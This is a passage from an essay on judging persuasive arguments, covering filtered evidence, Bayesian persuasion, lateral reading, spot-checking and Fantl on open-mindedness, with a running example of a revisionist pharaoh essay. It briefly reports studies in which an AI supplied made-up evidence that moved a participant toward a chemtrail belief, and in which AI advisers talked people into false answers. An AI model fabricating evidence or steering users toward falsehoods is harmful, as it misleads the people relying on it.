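Alexander's conclusion depends on true and false arguments being equally convincing, and they will rarely be exactly equal. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, makes this point against a related view, that you learn nothing from someone who chose their conclusion before looking for arguments (a source of what Yudkowsky and others call filtered evidence). Making a convincing argument is hard, dkl9 says, and for many false claims a clever person with ordinary resources can't do it. So if a claim has a convincing argument for it, that is some evidence that the claim is true. Readers who find that almost any falsehood can be made convincing are, in dkl9's view, convinced by the wrong things. (The post ends by wondering whether dkl9 had fixed on its conclusion in advance, and asking whether the reader is convinced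 anyway.)

This is right as far as it goes, but the evidence gets weaker as more people try to make the case. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, work through an example with scientific studies. Take a study that detects a real effect 20% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. A success has a likelihood ratio of 4:1, which raises a prior of 20% to 50%. But suppose five teams ran the study and journals printed only the successes. The ratio for seeing at least one success is then

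(1 − 0.8^5) ÷ (1 − 0.95^5) = 0.67 ÷ 0.23, or about 3:1

and 20% rises only to 43%. With 20 teams, the same formula gives about 1.5:1, and 20% rises only to 28%.

Ancient history attracts a lot of amateur theorists, and readers pass on the essays they find most convincing. Each amateur may have only a small chance of making a false chronology sound right, but somebody will eventually manage it, and that is the essay a reader in another field is likely to come across.

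A commenter in the discussion of *Epistemic learned helplessness* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, rightly objects that understanding an argument is very different from being unable to counter it. Someone who has followed each step of Euclid's proof about prime numbers would almost never have been convinced if the proof were wrong, so their conviction has a very large likelihood ratio. Ratios like 1.5:1 apply when a reader has only failed to counter an argument, as when they finish the pharaoh essay without thinking of an objection.

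### When a persuasive case should lower belief

Some people go further than Alexander and treat being persuaded as a warning sign, so they believe a strange claim less after reading a very polished case for it. This is reasonable only if the likelihood ratio is below 1, which means that a false claim is more likely than a true one to have such a polished case made for it.

Suppose that an essay has a 20% chance of being this polished if its claim is true and a 40% chance if the claim is false. The polish then halves the odds that the claim is true, from 1:19 to 0.5:19, which lowers its probability from 5% to about 2.6%.

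Anyone who accepts those figures must also believe a claim more after reading an unpolished essay for it. An essay has an 80% chance of being unpolished if its claim is true and a 60% chance if it's false, a ratio of 1.33:1, which raises a 5% belief to about 6.6%. The average belief after reading, weighted by how common each kind of essay is, must equal the starting belief. Polished essays make up 39% of the total, and 39% of 2.6 plus 61% of 6.6 is about 5. A reader who always believes the claim less afterward, whether the essay is polished or not, isn't responding to evidence.

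It isn't obvious that false claims get more polish than true ones, though a writer with strong evidence can perhaps persuade with dull prose, while one with weak evidence has to rely on style. The AI experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues offer a partial test. In the first, the AI's arguments for a theory scored 4.11 out of 5 and its arguments against scored 3.84, so a high rating was a slight sign that someone had heard the false side. But participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so they may have preferred the side that agreed with them. The biggest changes of mind were also more common after the case against a theory, so a very large change was, if anything, a sign that someone had heard the true side.

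There were exceptions. In the second experiment, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, after the AI supplied made-up evidence. A correction then brought that down to 10%. These results don't support a general rule that persuasive arguments are suspect.

A better reason for suspicion is that stronger evidence ought to exist and nobody has produced it. Chikina and Pegden imagine villagers with a list of animals that might live in a nearby forest. The villagers look for the exciting animals, ignore the dull ones, and keep their photographs in a museum. If the museum has many blurry photographs of an animal and no clear one, the animal probably isn't there, because people have been looking for it. An animal with no photographs may still live in the forest, since the villagers might have found it too dull to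 look for.

Suppose the list has 400 animals. Half of them exist, and the villagers are interested in half of the real animals and half of the nonexistent ones. Nobody looks for the other 200. When villagers search for an interesting animal, they get a blurry photograph 80% of the time if it exists and 40% of the time if it doesn't, because they mistake something else for it. Independently, they get a clear photograph 90% of the time if it exists and never if it doesn't. The museum then has only a blurry photograph for 48 animals, of which 8, or 17%, are real. It has no photograph for 262 animals, of which 102, or 39%, are real. An animal with only a blurry photograph is therefore less likely to exist than one with no photograph.

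The effect occurs only when interest varies a lot from one claim to another and better evidence would be easy to get if the claim were true. The pharaoh essay may meet both conditions. If enthusiasts have been trying to redate the dynasties for decades, and the best this writer can offer is a damaged stone, the reader can ask why nobody has dated material from the tombs. But the missing evidence is what counts against the claim, and a badly written essay with the same stone would have the same problem.

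### Evidence that is too good to be true

Perfect agreement can also be suspicious. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory can test it for a trace element found in British clay, but the test is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in 100 comes from a workshop that added the element during manufacture, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

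In this model, five positive tests in a row make the pot about 95% likely to be British. More positive tests then lower that probability. After 20 in a row it is about 62%, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have failed a few tests by then. The pot more likely came from one of the odd workshops, which are as common in Italy as in Britain.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. They assume, based on published experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the police have botched the line-up, for instance by making the suspect conspicuous, so that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, guilt is about 94% likely if three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% likely if ten do. The same reasoning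 supports a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, that a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted for a death sentence.

An essay can be too good to be true in the same way. Suppose the pharaoh essay discusses ten archaeological finds and every one supports the overlap. Evidence from so long ago is patchy, so a given find might fit the correct dates only 80% of the time. Even if the dynasties did overlap, all ten finds would fit only about 11% of the time. A writer who dropped every find that didn't fit would get ten out of ten whether or not the dynasties overlapped.

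This is a reason not to be impressed, but not yet a reason to believe the claim less than before. In the pot and line-up examples, the probability falls back towards its starting point of 50% but never below it. Gunn and colleagues point out that the result would change if the odd workshops were more common in one country. If 80% of them were British, a long run of positive tests would leave the pot 80% likely to be British. Likewise, a suspiciously perfect essay should lower a reader's confidence below their prior only if writers of such essays defend false claims more often than other writers on similar subjects do.

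### Why the plain essays you see may be more reliable

Even if how well an essay is written is unrelated to whether it is true, a reader might notice over the years that the well-written essays they come across turn out wrong more often than the plain ones. They might then conclude that good writing goes with falsehood.

Imagine 400 essays, half of them true and half false. In each half, 100 are well written and 100 are plain. An essay reaches you if it is true or well written, since people might share it for either reason, so you never see the 100 that are false and plain. Of the 300 you do see, all 100 plain essays are true, but only 100 of the 200 well-written ones are.

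A well-written essay is still 50% likely to be true, the same as before anyone shared anything. It looks bad only by comparison with the plain essays that were shared. So the right response is to trust a plain essay more because it reached you, but to trust a well-written one no less than you would any essay on that subject.

How far to take this depends on how essays reach you. If a friend who studies Egypt sends you 30 pages of dreadful prose, they must have some merit besides the writing. You can infer less from a site that promotes whatever people click on. Suppose that half of all essays are true, whether well written or plain, and that every well-written essay reaches you, along with 20% of the plain true ones and 10% of the plain false ones. Two-thirds of the plain essays you see are then true, compared with half of the well-written ones. If truth doesn't help an essay spread at all,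 this difference disappears.

Statisticians call this kind of effect Berkson's paradox, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion used it to explain why unorthodox views so often seem to have better arguments than orthodox ones. Sensible people seldom take up a position that is both unpopular and badly argued, so we rarely hear them defend one. Popular positions can last without good arguments because most people accept them without looking into them. Another commenter, for example, believes in plate tectonics but has never looked up the evidence. Someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking has probably looked it up to attack it, and would have a good chance of winning an argument with that commenter. Likewise, the pharaoh essay will sound better than anything the reader's friends can say for the textbook dates.

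### Arguments won against unprepared opponents

The pharaoh essay's author may have answered hundreds of comments without meeting a difficult objection. Masley (2025), in *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, thinks that experiences like this do people real harm. Someone takes up an extreme idea and meets many people who reject it. Nearly all of them are wrong about basic facts, and some say callous things, so the believer decides that the idea is probably right.

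Masley objects only to that last step. Most people know little about most subjects, so they would argue badly against the idea whether it was true or false. When Masley was a left-wing 17-year-old, a conservative acquaintance complained about a deal between America and Russia to scrap nuclear weapons, asking how America was supposed to fight terrorists without them. Masley took this as more evidence that conservatives were stupid, but now thinks it was no evidence about nuclear policy, let alone conservatives in general. Masley has also seen people judge Marxists and fellow vegans the same way.

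Suppose a random passer-by fails to produce a good objection 98% of the time if an idea is true and 97% of the time if it's false. Winning that argument multiplies the odds that the idea is true by about 1.01, and winning 50 of them multiplies the odds by about 1.7, even if each is independent of the others. Now suppose a well-informed critic fails to produce a good objection 60% of the time if the idea is true and 10% if it's false. Winning against that one critic multiplies the odds by 6. Masley therefore advises people with unusual ideas to find the best criticism they can, from people who know the basic facts and aren't just defending their own side.

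*The hazards of arguing against bad takes*, a blog post, recounts a conversation with a man who had been making the same argument for ten years. He said he had had the same discussion dozens of times and nobody had found a flaw, so his listener should give up. The listener realized that nobody would have found a flaw even if the man were completely wrong, because years of practice had given him a stock of ready answers. The post advises people not to concede just because they have no reply, but to go away and think if the question matters to them. Finding the flaw takes much less time than it took the other person to build up the answers.

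A reader who finishes the pharaoh essay is in this position too, having spent an hour on inscriptions the author has studied for years. The reader's failure to find a flaw is therefore worth about as much as a passing commenter's.

The agreement of an argument's most dedicated followers is weak evidence for a different reason, which is that readers who aren't convinced stop reading. Suppose a blogger argues for the new chronology in five posts, and each post loses a fifth of the remaining readers. Of 1,000 people who start, about 328 finish, all of them convinced. If a sceptic objects to one of the posts, these readers can truthfully reply that four out of five people who read that post accepted it. The blog's comment section will seem full of people who have studied the matter thoroughly and agree, whether or not the new chronology is right.

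### Estimating how often you are fooled

A reader who learns to ignore arguments about ancient history may begin to ignore them everywhere. Alexander says he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But the policy of ignoring arguments doesn't specify which fields those are, so someone who finds every difficult subject confusing could apply it to all of them. On LessWrong, one commenter complained that people should learn to tell good ideas from bad ones instead. Another replied that most people shouldn't trust their ability to do this in most fields.

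Ignoring arguments in a field you know well throws away a lot of evidence. Suppose arguments for true claims convince you 90% of the time, and arguments for false ones only 30%. Three independent arguments that convince you should then raise a 5% prior to 59%, while a reader who ignores arguments stays at 5%. This would be especially bad for anyone doing original research, who has to trust an idea long enough to find out where it leads.

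So you have to make the decision field by field, which requires a rough idea of how often false claims convince you in each one. You can estimate this from essays you read some years ago, as long as you count the ones that didn't convince you as well as the ones that did. Counting only the convincing essays gives the share of them that were false, but the calculation needs the share of false essays that were convincing. Suppose you have read 40 essays on questions that researchers have since settled. Sixteen were right, and 12 of those convinced you, which is 75%. Twenty-four were wrong, and 12 of those convinced you, which is 50%. Your likelihood ratio is then about 1.5:1. This figure is very rough, because with only 24 false essays, the true rate at which false essays convince you could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and you have probably forgotten many of the essays that didn't convince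 you.

Alexander's reading of rival cranks suggests a method that works even when nobody has settled the question. You can take five theories of the same event, at most one of which can be true, and read the best case for each, writing down how convinced you are before starting the next. If all five convince you, then at least four false theories have done so. That means you find false claims in that field convincing nearly every time, so no argument you read there should move you much.

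A friend can help you estimate how you respond to true claims as well, by copying the design of the quiz experiment. The friend picks a question from the field, tosses a coin to decide whether to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, and reveals the truth after you have written down your verdict. Hearing the answer is essential, as it was for the participants studied by Jones and colleagues, whose own confidence wasn't a good substitute. After the last conversation of the fourth experiment, they were 78% sure of their answers on average and 61% of the answers were right. (The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that half the participants had got wrong at first, which accounts for some of the gap.)

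Even rough figures of your own are useful, because people differ so much. In the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, Claude persuaded some people only 10% of the time and others every time. Each person answered ten questions, so some of that difference was luck, but an average across hundreds of people is still a poor guide to any one reader.

Suppose the reader of the pharaoh essay arrives at 90% and 60%. Being convinced then raises the claim's probability from 5% to about 7%, and rereading the essay won't raise it further. But if the reader finds a test that the claim is ten times as likely to pass if true as if false, and it passes, the odds rise from 1.5:19 to 15:19, or about 44%.

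## Checking an essay's facts and finding what it leaves out

A reader could look up every fact in the pharaoh essay, find no mistakes, and still end up with a false belief, because the writer chose which facts to mention. So besides checking the facts, the reader has to find out what the writer left out. This is harder, because nothing on the page shows where evidence is missing.

### How true statements mislead

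In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds, but none is perfectly reliable. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then lists above it every sign that favours box B, leaving out those that favour box A.

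All of those signs may be real, but the arguer would have written the same last line wherever the diamond was, so that line is evidence only of which owner paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious person who first lists the signs for both boxes and then writes an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. Different signs would have led the curious person to a different number, so the number is evidence of where the diamond is.

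Most bloggers already believe their conclusion when they start writing, and few sell it to the highest bidder. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, examines the quality of the process that produced the conclusion. If the pharaoh blogger compared inscriptions for two years before taking a view, that view has some weight even though the essay is one-sided, but it has very little if the idea came from a novel.

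The arguer's list is filtered evidence, which is evidence selected by someone who wants you to believe a particular conclusion. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky shows why the selection matters with a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. He flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how he decided which flips to report.

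| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them either way | 89% |
| Wanted to report three heads and would have done so whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

In the first case each head doubles the odds, which gives 8:1. In the last case the other seven flips must have been tails, so three doublings and seven halvings give 1:16. In the middle case, a coin that favours heads produces at least three heads 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.4:1. The speaker says the same true sentence in all three cases, and most persuasive essayists resemble the speaker in the middle case, who wanted three heads.

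In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky adds that your belief should rise while a clever arguer is still making points, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because you then know there are no more. Another commenter suggests asking what list of points the arguer could have put together if the evidence were evenly balanced, and raising your belief only if the actual list is better. For the pharaoh essay, this means asking how good a case a capable writer could make for two dynasties that never overlapped.

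Yudkowsky also warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. If an argument annoys you, you probably already know the subject, including the best evidence for your own side. In that case you have no reason to think that much unseen evidence supports you, and the arguer's facts still count.

### Good reasons with something missing

Breakey uses the term "rational manipulation" for giving good reasons while deliberately withholding relevant evidence. In Breakey's example, Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her pro-choice view, which she sincerely believes and thinks she can justify. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view, and she keeps quiet about them because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold them. Breakey's definition requires all of these conditions.

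Breakey thinks Anna has wronged Bob, even though she has told him nothing false and may even have led him to the truth. Bob presumably joined the discussion to decide based on everything he would consider relevant, and Anna's method works only if he doesn't know about it. She has also treated his judgment as an obstacle to get around.

Leaving things out isn't always manipulation. A writer with limited space has a good excuse for using it all on what seem the strongest points, though the excuse gets weaker as the essay gets longer. People also expect a salesperson or a politician to present one side, and can look elsewhere for the other. But a writer who mentions an awkward fact in small print so that nobody will notice it hasn't disclosed it.

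A blogger who writes 10,000 words on the pharaohs but omits the one objection every Egyptologist would raise can't blame lack of space. If the essay looks like neutral history, the blogger also can't say that readers expected only one side. A blogger who doesn't know about the objection isn't manipulating anyone, but the reader is missing the same evidence.

### A judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

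*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an advocate can substantially influence a reader who knows they are an advocate, even if that reader is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

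Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everybody, since only 30% of defendants are guilty and she convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise that to 60% with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, so an implicated defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty. In the model, the judge convicts when the two verdicts are equally good, so she convicts everyone implicated. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent and go free. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

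No other design could get more convictions. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and 30 guilty defendants can't make up half of any group larger than 60. In general, when the threshold is higher than the prior,

highest possible conviction rate = prior ÷ threshold = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

The judge's average belief doesn't change, as Bayes' rule requires, since 60% of 50% plus 40% of zero is 30%. The prosecutor gains because the judge would have acquitted those 40 people anyway, so he loses no convictions by making her certain that they are innocent.

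The judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, so nobody has deceived her. But the investigation hasn't helped her either. She reaches the right verdict for 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, or 70 out of 100, and she would have done as well by acquitting everyone without listening. A reader can likewise correctly allow for an author's bias and still do what the author wanted.

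Readers of essays are usually worse off than the judge, because they don't know how the writer gathered the evidence and the writer can hide whatever turned out badly. Like her, though, they can protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33%, of cases, and to reach that rate he would need an investigation that implicated only about three of every 70 innocent people. A writer who knows the audience is hard to satisfy has a similar reason to find better evidence.

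### When silence counts as bad news

A sceptical audience can sometimes force an advocate to reveal everything. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model costing less over its lifetime than some competitors. A sceptical buyer will wonder about the competitors missing from the chart. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that under certain conditions such buyers learn everything relevant that the seller knows.

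Suppose that every furnace has an efficiency rating from one to five, that each rating is equally common, and that sellers can hide a rating but can't fake one. If buyers assumed that a furnace with a hidden rating was average, a three, sellers with fours and fives would show theirs. The hidden ratings would then average two, so sellers with threes would show theirs as well. Sellers with twos would then show theirs to distinguish themselves from the ones. Only the ones would stay hidden, so buyers could infer that a hidden rating was a one.

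This depends on the demanding assumptions that the seller can't lie, communicating costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom accepts that the last assumption is extreme, because it means the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone reading about the pharaohs can't verify that. If the blogger mentions no find that contradicts the overlap, the blogger may be hiding one, the blogger may never have heard of one, or there may be none.

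Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, which is much closer to what an essayist does. Suppose archaeologists have made 40 finds that bear on the two dynasties, and only ten fit the overlap. The blogger can still fill an essay with those ten, so the reader needs to know how many finds there were to choose from.

The buyers in these models always draw the right conclusion from silence, but real people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one participant had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the recipients weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback, which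 readers of essays seldom get.

Silence is most informative when you can name what's missing. If a blogger writing about two dynasties explains how carbon-14 decays but never gives a carbon date for either, a reader can ask for one in the comments. If the blogger replies to everybody else and ignores that question, they probably have no date that supports their argument. But the reader has to know what to ask for, and they won't learn that from the essay.

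### Leave the page

In 2010 the Washington Post reported that a history textbook for fourth-graders in Virginia said thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done her research on the internet, where her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that describes itself as patriotic, historical and educational.

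Wineburg and McGrew (2017) begin *Lateral Reading* with this case, then look at how people judge unfamiliar websites. They watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students think aloud while using live sites. In one task, participants had up to five minutes to assess each of two articles about bullying. The first came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the main professional body in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The second came from that main body, the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. Both sites had logos and mottos, and the breakaway group's site looked official.

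Wineburg and McGrew gave participants two points for an accurate, specific description of a site, one for a vague or indecisive description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two groups as equally trustworthy. For the breakaway group's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2 points, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker thought the Academy's site was more reliable. Historians often said both were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly preferred the breakaway group's site.

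The historians and students mostly stayed on a site and studied it, while the fact-checkers read laterally, taking a quick look and then opening new tabs to see what others said about it. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the breakaway group's site before searching for the group's name. He read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper stories and other reports, and went back to the article on bullying after a minute and 20 seconds.

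The study was small, and it compared people who do this for a living with people who don't. It also scored judgments about organizations, and a disreputable organization can still give good advice about bullying. The historians' results are the most useful to someone reading an essay, because historians question documents professionally. Their close reading didn't help much, since whoever runs a site decides what goes on it. Education Week (2023) gives another example, the International Life Sciences Institute, a nutrition research group with food industry funding. However carefully you read its website, you wouldn't learn that the sweet maker Mars left because it didn't want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021.

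People can learn to read laterally. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers in one urban district to give six one-hour lessons over three months. Their students improved significantly more than matched classes at judging whether online material was credible. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students learned the fact-checkers' strategies in an online course without live classes. Judging websites well should help people form true beliefs, though it isn't quite the same thing.

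For the pharaoh essay, the reader can search for the blogger's name, then the temple inscription, and then how Egyptologists date the two dynasties. Searching for the kings' names is more likely to turn up specialists than searching for "phantom centuries", the blogger's own phrase, which will mostly turn up the blogger's admirers. If nobody has written about the blogger, the reader can still look up the claims.

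### Check some claims at random

Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, checks whether individual claims in nonfiction books are true. These "epistemic spot checks" rule out obviously bad books before she spends much time on them, and they teach her something about the subject. They aren't meant to show that a whole book is correct.

It's best to choose the claims at random. Readers who choose for themselves tend to pick claims that are easy to look up, such as famous dates and names, and the writer was probably most careful with those. You can number the factual claims and use a random number generator on your phone to pick five. You can then open the source for each one to see whether it supports what the writer attributes to it, because a real source can still be irrelevant.

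Suppose that a careless writer gets 20% of claims wrong and a careful writer gets 2% wrong. Their chances of passing five random checks are

careless: 0.8^5 = 33%

careful: 0.98^5 = 90%

The careful writer is therefore about 2.8 times as likely as the careless one to pass all five checks. If you began with even odds, you should now be about 73% sure that this writer is the careful one. Ten clean checks would raise that to 88%. Finding at least one mistake in five checks is more informative, because it happens to the careless writer 67% of the time and to the careful one only 10% of the time. It lowers the chance that you are reading the careful writer from 50% to about 13%.

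These figures indicate how careful the writer is in general, but they are much weaker evidence that the particular claims the argument needs are true. If the pharaoh essay makes 50 factual claims, 45 of them correct, and its conclusion depends on the five that are wrong, five random checks would miss all of the wrong ones 58% of the time. So the reader should also check the claims that Elizabeth calls "load-bearing", which the conclusion can't do without. Rewriting the pharaoh essay's argument as premises already identified the main ones: what the damaged inscription says, and whether scribes named dead kings beside living ones.

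### Texts that are easy or hard to check

Elizabeth, who noticed that some books took far longer to check than others, uses "epistemic legibility" to mean how easily a text can be checked. In a legible text, readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and how to test them. The claim "Historically, England was rich" isn't very legible. A writer who gives a specific figure for England's GDP in 1700, and names the method and the tax records behind it, has made a legible claim even if the figure is wrong.

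Elizabeth gives the historian Bret Devereaux as an example of a legible and mostly accurate writer. Devereaux argues that Sparta was unusually unequal. He reports that Spartans could kill helots, the people they enslaved, without penalty, while Athenian law treated killing a slave as murder. He cites ancient authors for several of these facts and infers that Spartan slavery was brutal even by the standards of the time, so a reader who disagrees can check the sources or question the inference.

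A text can be easy to check and still be wrong. Elizabeth thinks Carol Dweck's *Mindset*, a book about how beliefs about ability affect learning, is badly mistaken. But Dweck described exactly how the experimenters praised the children, which let Scott Alexander object that the groups heard almost the same thing yet behaved very differently afterwards. By contrast, early in the covid pandemic, American and international health agencies said the virus wasn't airborne because its particles were larger than five microns, but didn't explain where that limit came from. A researcher spent dozens or perhaps hundreds of hours tracing it, probably to studies of tuberculosis.

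It can be hard to tell how easy a text is to check until you try. Elizabeth remembered James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states, as very easy to check. Then she looked up its date for the first walled state and found a walled city 3,000 years older. The two dates didn't necessarily conflict, since a city needn't be a state. But when she went back to see what Scott meant by "state", the book's most important term, she found no definition in the introduction or the first three chapters. Scott defines it only about halfway through the book, and she thinks his definition is inadequate.

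Writers whose claims are easy to check are also easier to argue with. A blogger who gives page numbers may get a dozen corrections while a vaguer one gets none, so the number of corrections is a poor guide to which blogger is more accurate.

The main objection to relying on checks like these is that accurate facts can be used to support a bad inference. Elizabeth describes advertisements for alternative medicines that begin with exact, properly cited numbers of neurons and neurotransmitters. The advertisements then imply that the product works on those neurotransmitters, without explaining what it does to them, and end with vague claims about wellness. A reader who checked a sample of the numbers would find them all correct. Checking a sample of the stated claims can't catch the bad inference, from acting on neurotransmitters to feeling better, because the advertiser never states it.

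The reader therefore has to write down the missing step and check it like any other claim. Elizabeth lists some signs that an argument may be missing a step. The writer might answer every objection, but with answers that contradict each other. Or the reader might feel they understand the argument, excitedly tell their friends about it, and find they can't answer their friends' obvious questions.

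### Look for the best opposing case

Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing two people who filter it in opposite directions. The theory, as Yudkowsky describes it in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that one of the two will have a motive to bring up any given piece of evidence. For the diamond, he thinks two clever arguers would be almost as good as one curious inquirer. But the diamond is in one of only two boxes, and real questions often have more than two answers. For instance, the textbook dates might be wrong by 30 years, and neither the blogger nor a loyal defender of the textbooks would have much reason to say so.

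The most useful opponent is a specialist who has replied to the essay. If there isn't one, a specialist's account of why the dynasties ruled in sequence will usually show what the blogger left out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post finds that a quick look at the case against something works very well, because a good objection will be clear and a weak one is probably the best the other side could do. That's reasonable if capable people have tried to rebut the claim. But Egyptologists may never have heard of the blog, in which case a weak objection shows only that the reader hasn't found a good opponent.

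An AI model can help fill this gap, and it's safest to consult it before showing it the essay. The reader can ask what evidence specialists use to date the two dynasties, and what else would have to change if they had overlapped by two centuries. The answer might include letters from foreign kings, carbon dates, or records of how long each pharaoh reigned. Anything on that list that the blogger doesn't discuss is a possible omission. The reader can then give the model the essay and ask which premises an Egyptologist would be most likely to reject, and why.

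An AI model asked for the best case against an essay will usually produce one whether or not the essay is right, so the existence of that case is no evidence against the essay, though any true claims in it might be. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling an AI to be accurate greatly reduced its false claims but didn't eliminate them, so the reader should ask for accurate claims with references and then read the references.

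The reader's own reaction to the AI's case isn't much use either, because Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers talked undecided people into false answers about as often as true ones. Someone who is convinced by the blogger and then by the AI has mostly learned that they are easily persuaded about ancient Egypt. It may help to ask the AI for each side's case in separate conversations, without revealing which side you favour, and to compare only the points you can verify. The names of specialists and the titles of their books are often the most valuable part of the answer, provided that these people and books exist.

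### Wait before acting

These checks take time, so they are only useful to a reader who hasn't already acted on the essay. How sure you need to be before acting depends on what you would gain if the claim is true and lose if it's false:

act only if probability > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example minds both mistakes equally, so her threshold is 50%. Suppose an essay has convinced someone to move their savings into a new investment, and they would lose four times as much if the essay is wrong as they would gain if it's right. Their threshold is then 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

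Even a reader above the threshold may do better to wait. If this investor is 85% sure and acts immediately, the expected gain is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25. If a week of checking would expose a false claim two-thirds of the time and never count against a true one, the chance of acting on a false claim drops from 15% to 5%, and the expected gain rises to 0.85 × 1 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.65. The week is worth taking unless the delay loses the investor more than 0.4. A writer who insists that readers act today is asking them to give up that week, so the first thing to check is whether the deadline is real.

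Waiting also gives critics time to respond. Suppose specialists would publish a strong rebuttal within a month 60% of the time if the pharaoh essay's claim is false, and 5% of the time if it's true. A month without a rebuttal has a likelihood ratio of 95:40, or about 2.4:1, in favour of the claim. But if no specialist reads the blog, a month without a rebuttal is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it isn't evidence for either. The reader could send the essay to an Egyptologist and wait for an answer before recommending it to friends.

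## Standing by a belief when you cannot refute the argument

Suppose the Egyptologist never answers, and the blogger publishes a longer version of the pharaoh essay that supports the weak premises with a statistical study of how temple scribes used royal names. The reader spends an evening on it, finds each step convincing and can't say what is wrong. Many people would think an honest reader must now either refute the argument or lose some confidence in the textbook dates.

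In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a third choice, keeping the belief at full strength. If you know a conclusion is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, and he thinks you can know this without finding the flaw. Scott Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness was a policy for fields where he couldn't tell good arguments from bad. Fantl's claim covers only people who know they are right, but he applies it to disputes about morality, politics and religion, which many people feel able to judge.

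### Being open-minded toward an argument

Some philosophers think being open-minded means admitting that any of your beliefs could be wrong. Fantl objects that someone can admit this and still refuse to change their mind. On his account, you are open-minded toward an argument if you meet three conditions. The first is that you don't resist it out of fear, prejudice or wishful thinking. The second is that you don't unreasonably break the rules of careful inquiry, for instance by reading only one side. The third is that you are willing to be significantly persuaded if you spend significant time on the argument, find the steps compelling and can't locate a flaw. He calls this the Platonic conception, because speakers in Plato's dialogues keep insisting that people must refute a claim or accept it.

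Fantl illustrates the last condition with the assassination of President Kennedy. A conspiracy theorist argues that Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, so three shots took 6.9 seconds, and Oswald can't have fired them in the official 5.6 seconds. The standard answer is that the clock starts at the first shot, so three shots take only 4.6 seconds. If the theorist listens patiently, has nothing to protect, and admits that the answer looks right, but still won't lower their confidence at all, Fantl calls them closed-minded, and here the closed-mindedness is irrational.

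Fantl uses "closed-minded" as a description rather than an insult, so being closed-minded in his sense isn't always irrational. For example, someone who refuses to be moved by a trick proof that 1 equals 0 is closed-minded toward the proof, and is right to be.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

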